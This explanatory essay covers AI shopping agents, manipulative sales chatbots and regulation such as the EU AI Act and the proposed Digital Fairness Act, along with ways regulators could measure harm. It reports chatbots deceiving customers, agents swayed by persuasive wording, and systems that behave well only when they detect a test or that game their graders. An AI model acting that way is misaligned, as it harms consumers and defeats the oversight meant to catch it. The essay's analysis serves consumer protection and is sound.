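Sellers can influence a shopping agent with wording alone. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this effect as a price increase. They showed an agent two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The percentage increase at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. They ran 113,472 trials with seven language models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products.

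When prices were equal, agents chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for six of the cues, so those six looked equally powerful. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For £100 headphones, the weakest was worth £1.60 to the seller and the strongest £21.40. It can be reasonable for an agent to pay more for a product with 10,000 previous buyers, if the claim is true. But agents also paid one of the largest premiums for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over one that 1 in 10 return, even though the two statements mean the same thing.

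Buecheler and colleagues swapped the order of the products between trials because agents tended to favour the first one. This bias is easy to miss if position isn't recorded, because an agent that always took the first option would choose each product half the time and appear to have no preference.

### Why a more accurate buyer can face higher prices

Sellers may respond to the mistakes agents make. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two firms selling subscriptions with complicated fees. Each firm chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units, and described its fees plainly, in a different order, or in a form that needed converting. A language model then chose one of the two subscriptions or bought nothing. One version of the model had a calculator, and another received verified totals for each subscription.

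The buyer with the calculator picked the best option 84.00% of the time, and the one with the totals 68.57%. Ning then worked out which prices the sellers would choose by looking for patterns of behaviour in which neither seller could earn more by changing its own. In the worst such outcome for consumers, their surplus was 32.92 units with the calculator and 53.06 with the totals.

A less accurate shopping agent can save its owner money if its choices respond more to price. Suppose that 50 out of 100 agents of one type choose a firm when its markup is £4 a month, and 40 still do at £8. The firm earns £200 a month at the lower markup and £320 at the higher one, so it charges £8. If 50 out of 100 agents of another type choose the firm at £4 but only 20 do at £8, the firm would earn just £160 at the higher markup, so it would charge £4. The second type could therefore get its owners a lower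 price even if it made more mistakes overall.

Ning's ranking of verified totals above calculators is uncertain. Verified totals still did better when Ning kept the sellers' strategies fixed and tried them in new scenarios. But when Ning recalculated the strategies for different samples of scenarios, the advantage ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 units, so it could be zero or negative. The result gives good reason to test agents against sellers that can adapt, but it is weak evidence for preferring verified totals to calculators.

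### Who pays for the agent

An agent that earns commission may have a reason to recommend the wrong product. Suppose one insurer charges £280 and pays the agent's owner £10 for each new customer, while another charges £300 for the same cover and pays £40. The owner earns £30 more if the agent recommends the second policy, and the customer pays £20 more. The owner may also earn nothing if the agent tells someone to stay with their current insurer.

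Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, analyse a similar conflict on shopping platforms. In their model, a platform earns more from one of two products and chooses which one the customer sees first. If customers don't know how it chooses, the best outcome for the platform is one where it always shows the more profitable product first. Transparency helps customers who think the more profitable product might well suit them, but it can harm those who think it probably won't. The platform may show these customers the poorer match first so that they keep looking, and some will buy it because they don't have time to continue.

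Many people already use shopping assistants run by companies that have their own interests in what users buy. Affonso reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to more than 700 million weekly users, and that 250 million customers have used Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's own shop. Charging users a monthly fee would remove the need for commissions, but it would also give them another subscription they might forget about. A £5 monthly fee comes to £60 a year, so a user whose assistant saved them £50 on insurance and nothing else would be £10 worse off.

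### Whether people will attend to it

The people who would gain most from a shopping agent may be the least likely to set one up. Someone who never opens renewal letters has no particular reason to look for software that reads them. Banks or phone makers could reach these people by switching an agent on by default, but whoever chose the default would then have a great deal of influence over their purchases.

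Checking the agent's choices would only partly protect consumers. In Affonso's simulation, consumers who overrode half of those choices still lost 15.1%, and inattentive people would probably override far fewer. If an agent asks permission before every switch, inattentive people may ignore its requests as they ignore other notices. An agent that switches without asking could help them, but they would also be the least likely to realise that it had chosen a worse policy or raised its own fee.

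## Whether rules on results can constrain manipulation by AI

The FCA can act on an excessive renewal price without finding out why the insurer charged it. The EU's law on AI manipulation can also apply when nobody intended harm, but a regulator enforcing it has to prove much more than a gap between two prices.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act contains two bans that took effect on 2 February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the fullest explanation of both. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* says that the guidelines don't bind courts but will probably influence them, and that penalties could be imposed from 2 August 2025.

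Point (a) applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. An image shown too briefly to notice is subliminal, and a false claim meant to change someone's decision is deceptive. The European Commission counts systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so" as purposefully manipulative, although the term seems to require intent. A system might copy manipulation from its training data, or learn it because people's ratings reward it, as the chatbot that invented ticket bookings did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a technique can count even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it.

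The technique must have either "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water. If some users are likely to follow the advice and have a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider wanted to make them healthier. But a firm has a partial defence if it took appropriate steps to prevent serious harm and the manipulation was incidental. Insurers have no such defence under the price-walking ban, where a bug counts as a breach however careful the firm was.

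Material distortion means the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A regulator only has to show that this is likely. It normally considers the average member of the group the system targets, but it can look at particular people if the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception is important for chatbots, which have a different conversation with every customer.

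The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29* includes harm to financial interests, but the Act sets no minimum amount. The guidelines tell regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. Suppose a chatbot persuades a million people to pay for another month of a service they don't want, at £10 each. The firm takes £10 million, but a regulator would struggle to argue that any one customer's loss is significant.

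Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must again prove material distortion and significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's examples include pushing unnecessary insurance policies on older people with reduced cognitive capacity and using AI to charge people on lower incomes more for the same cover. An AI pricing system that kept raising the premium of a man with dementia, as Mr A's insurer did, might therefore break the law if a regulator could show that it exploited his condition.

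Most inattentive customers don't fit these categories. Someone who stops haggling because of a promotion at work isn't old, disabled or poor. Loneliness doesn't count under point (b) either, although a companion app that exploits it might breach point (a). The guidelines also exclude systems that target people by broad characteristics such as phone model, which would probably exclude the bandit algorithm that learned to show a faint cancellation link to people with old phones.

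Firms that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

### Unfairness in American and British law

American law makes it easier to add up small losses. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, and it has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The million unwanted £10 payments could therefore qualify, though the firm might argue that customers could have avoided them by reading their bank statements.

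Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans practices that are misleading, aggressive or short of professional diligence if they are likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Under the Act, the average consumer is reasonably observant, so this test protects inattentive people poorly, but a regulator can sometimes consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead.

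The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces these rules, told businesses in 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, just as they are for what their staff do. In 2025, the FCA said it would rely on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty and didn't plan new ones for AI.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not they cause significant harm. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, and that the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover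 in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the Council of member states must still agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after they enter into force.

The proposal also blacklists ten designs, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A cancellation chatbot that keeps asking a subscriber to reconsider is an obvious target of this rule, but a court might have to decide whether the chatbot's replies are part of an interface.

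The rule on personalised pricing is weaker because it would ban harmful prices based on profiling only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. It wouldn't oblige traders to process more personal data to find out. A trader whose optimiser has only renewal rates doesn't learn this from it, and the rule would give the trader a reason not to seek the information.

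One article of the Digital Fairness Act would cover shopping agents. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider earned anything for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. This would cover commissions like the £40 in the earlier insurance example if the article did not exclude financial services. Confirmation requests would also help little if customers approved them without reading them.

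Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the proposal but leave open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices.

### What made the insurance rule workable

Unlike the British insurance rule, none of these laws sets a numerical limit that a firm can check every day. The insurance rule depends on a measurable result, a benchmark to compare it with, regular data and a manager responsible for compliance. The table lists possible equivalents for a chatbot that sells subscriptions.

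| | Home and motor insurance | Chatbot that sells subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Renewal price | Share of purchases that customers later choose to keep |
| Comparator | Price for an equivalent new customer | The same share for a system not trained or told to sell |
| Data | Prices by tenure | Outcomes by type of customer, with a sample of transcripts |
| Manager | Confirms compliance each year | Signs off the objective, the instructions and the outcomes |

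An insurer already has every renewal price in its database. A chatbot firm's database records that someone bought a subscription, but not whether they understood it or still want it, so the firm would have to collect that information separately.

The insurer can also produce the comparison by entering the same customer's details as if the customer were new. A chatbot firm could give a customer's last message to another model and compare the two replies. That works for a single reply, but a different reply would have changed the rest of the conversation, so the firm can only learn what customers would have bought by trying the other model on real people.

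Regular data on AI sales conversations would be harder to interpret than insurance data. The FCA can combine millions of insurance records because they all have prices and dates, but someone has to judge transcripts. If a firm used another language model to do that, its sales model might learn to produce what that model rates highly. Data on outcomes, such as refunds and cancellations, would be less vulnerable to this.

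The requirement that a manager sign off is the easiest part of the rules to copy. But the signature is only as reliable as the manager's information, and IAG's executive manager for pricing needed colleagues to explain how his own firm calculated renewal prices. Two firms may also be involved, since a shop often uses a model that another company trained. The shop's manager could answer for the model's instructions and results, but only the developer knows what the training rewarded.

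### Test customers who do and don't pay attention

A regulator could pair attentive and inattentive test customers and have, say, 500 of each ask a chatbot to cancel identical subscriptions. The attentive testers know what they pay and ask for written confirmation. The inattentive ones believe whatever the chatbot tells them and leave when it says goodbye. A month later, the regulator checks whose payments have stopped.

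If 92% of the attentive testers succeed but only 74% of the inattentive ones do, the chatbot has a problem, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. Payments need checking as well as transcripts, because a chatbot can lie equally often to both groups and still harm the trusting one more, as in the customer-service experiments.

The test can find only the weaknesses that its designers think to include. If a chatbot manipulates people who mention a bereavement, and no tester mentions one, the firm passes. A few test conversations also can't reproduce months of using a companion app.

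A firm could pass the test by treating both groups equally badly. An insurer that charges everyone a high price loses its attentive customers, but a firm that obstructs everyone who tries to cancel has less to lose, because those customers are already leaving. The regulator would therefore need to set a minimum success rate as well as a limit on the gap. An optimiser might also learn to recognise testers, whose accounts may have no viewing history. Real subscribers who volunteer to cancel as part of the test would be harder to detect.

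### Asking customers again

Another test is to ask people some weeks after a sale whether they want to keep what they bought. A bank does something similar by accident when it replaces a customer's card, because the customer may have to enter the new card details to keep a subscription.

The measured share of customers who decline a subscription depends on how the regulator treats silence. Suppose a firm asks 1,000 customers whether they want to keep their subscription, and 200 say yes, 100 say no and 700 don't answer. The share who decline is 10% of everyone asked, 33% of those who answered, or 80% if silence counts as declining. Counting silence as a wish to stay would repeat the mistake of automatic renewal. To get a real choice, the firm would have to pause the subscription until the customer answered. It could do this for a random sample, so that most customers avoided the nuisance.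 The method would be dangerous for insurance, where a pause could leave someone without cover.

Even a real choice about whether to keep a product is a limited test of manipulation. People who still believe a false claim will keep the product, and so may people whom a companion chatbot has made dependent. The simulated users who rated a therapy chatbot highly for encouraging their harmful habits would probably have renewed. The test also comes too late for purchases that can't be undone.

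A firm that controls the question can influence the answer, for example by asking just after a popular series comes out or by offering a free month the day before it asks. If the chatbot asks the question and its reward depends on the answer, it will learn how to get a yes. The regulator should therefore set the wording and choose the dates at random, and a bank or another independent body could send the message.

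### A hold-out group

A high share of declined purchases doesn't show that the chatbot caused them, because some products disappoint people however honestly a firm sells them. To measure the chatbot's effect, the firm could send a random 5% of visitors to a neutral system, with no training on sales and no instruction to sell. After eight weeks, the firm would ask the buyers in both groups to confirm their purchases.

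| For every 10,000 visitors | Neutral system | Sales-trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 500 | 750 |
| Keep the subscription when asked | 300 | 375 |
| Decline or don't answer | 200 | 375 |

The sales-trained system makes 250 more sales, a 50% increase, but only 30% of the extra customers (75) choose to stay. An ordinary A/B test would report only the increase in sales, while this one also measures how many customers choose to stay.

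Some of those 175 people may have heard an honest pitch and changed their minds. A good salesperson persuades people who weren't sure, and they are more likely to leave later. The insurance rule has a natural limit in the new customer's price, but here the regulator would have to pick a somewhat arbitrary number, such as requiring at least half of the extra sales to last.

The comparison also misses manipulation that both systems share. The untrained models in the earlier experiments sometimes misrepresented products, and models with no business goal still produced manipulative web pages. Averages can hide harm to a few people. If the sales-trained system exploits one buyer in 50, the neutral group of 500 contains only about ten buyers it would have exploited, too few for a useful comparison. Small firms would have trouble measuring even the average effect.

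A firm might sabotage the neutral system. If that system confused buyers so much that only 52% of them kept their subscriptions, the 50% rate for the sales-trained system would look normal. Training the neutral system on transcripts from the sales-trained one would have a similar effect. A regulator could prevent both by approving the neutral system and requiring the firm to leave it unchanged. The firm might then put the sales pressure in emails or web pages that both groups see, so the measurement should cover everything the customer pays the firm, and the neutral group should get neutral emails too.

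### Harm that has no price

All three tests work best for payments that a customer can stop. They work less well when a companion app takes up people's time or affects their friendships, or when a chatbot gives harmful health advice for free.

Some of these effects can still be measured. In the experiment on companion chatbots, the extra time that manipulative replies produced could be measured against an ordinary farewell, a baseline much like the price for a new customer. The law may also be moving in this direction, since the proposed Digital Fairness Act would recognise that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision.

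But a regulator can't easily decide how many extra seconds are too many, and it could take years to find out whether an app has damaged someone's friendships. For harms like these, the regulator would do better to ban particular designs or investigate serious injuries individually.

### Persuasion and the meaning of manipulation

People also disagree about what manipulation is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger find that definitions depend on whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The phrase "as if" means an outsider can judge intent from behaviour without settling whether software has intentions.

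Carroll and colleagues' definition leaves out harm, which the AI Act requires, and includes intent, which the Act does not require. A companion chatbot that begs a user to stay may not count as manipulative under their definition, because begging is not very covert, even though it keeps people in conversations they have tried to end.

A rule on results avoids part of this argument. The FCA, for example, could compare two prices without defining exploitation. But someone still has to choose the result, which involves judging what is good for people. Asking customers again after eight weeks assumes that their later decision is better than their earlier one. That is reasonable for a forgotten subscription, but less so for a gym membership, where the decision to join in January may have been the better one.

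Rules on results could catch lawful persuasion by mistake. The European Commission says that persuasion is transparent, gives people accurate information and respects their freedom to choose, while manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. A chatbot can do both in one conversation, such as by quoting a correct price and then inventing a deadline. Counting only the sales that customers later reject reduces this risk to honest sellers but doesn't remove it.

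Wrongly penalising a firm matters more when the penalty is larger. When an insurer's renewal price is £30 too high, a £30 refund corrects most of the harm, so the FCA can apply a strict rule. A fine of 7% of turnover needs stronger proof, and the Commission's narrow reading of Article 5 reflects that. A limit on rejected sales would work better if a breach led to refunds and changes to the chatbot before any fine.

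### Systems that recognise a test

A chatbot might behave well only when it expects an inspection. The guidelines say that the Act may prohibit a system that stops its bad behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards, if it is likely to cause significant harm. But a regulator must first detect this behaviour, which could be hard if training has taught the system to aim for whatever its grader rewards, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's o3.

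This is a serious problem for test customers and a smaller one for the other two methods, which measure what happens to real customers during ordinary business. Under those methods, a chatbot can't behave well for the test without also treating real customers well, unless it can tell which customers the firm will ask to confirm. The firm should therefore choose the sample after the sale.

### Rules on intent, design and training

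Intent still matters for deciding how severely to punish a firm. A company that receives evidence of accidental sign-ups and keeps the page anyway, as the FTC alleged Amazon did, deserves a larger fine than one that corrects a bug. Language models can make intent easier to prove, because firms often write their objectives into the instructions. A regulator that finds "do not let the customer cancel" in a chatbot's instructions doesn't need a statistical test. But a rule that depended on intent would miss a chatbot that learned the same behaviour from its reward.

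Design rules are quicker to enforce. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that making regulators prove unfairness case by case hasn't worked well, and welcomes the proposed blacklist because it would set clear boundaries. But a language model can produce tactics that aren't on any list. Under the proposal, the Commission could respond by adding new designs to the blacklist without a full legislative process, and, as Sibony and colleagues note, traders couldn't do anything that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

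Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical of the rules on addictive features, a category that includes some AI interactions. Firms would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Inattentive people are the least likely to find an off switch, so turning the features off by default would have protected them much more.

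A regulator could also control what firms train their systems to do. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (2023), Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen define algorithmic harm as the exploitation of consumers' lack of information or behavioural biases. They recommend better disclosure and more transparency about algorithms, and think regulators should in some cases police how algorithms are designed and used. For a sales chatbot, that might mean banning any reward for a sale until the customer has confirmed it.

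Such a rule could prevent harm instead of measuring it afterwards. But the AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A firm can therefore train a manipulative sales model on simulated customers without breaking the Act, as long as it doesn't release the model or test it on the public.

But a ban on one objective has the same weakness as a ban on using tenure in a pricing model. A firm that can't train its chatbot on sales could train it on customer ratings instead, and a chatbot trained that way also learned to deceive its users. The DSA Observatory (2026) prefers a broader rule, under which exploiting people's digital vulnerability would breach a firm's duty of professional diligence. That would cover any objective, but a regulator would have to challenge firms' justifications one at a time, as the FCA does under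 the Consumer Duty.

A regulator could combine these approaches by using results to decide which firms to investigate. If too few of a chatbot's extra sales survived, the firm would have to refund the customers and hand over records of its training objectives, instructions and experiments. The regulator could then fine the firm if those records showed that it had planned the outcome, or had known about it and carried on.
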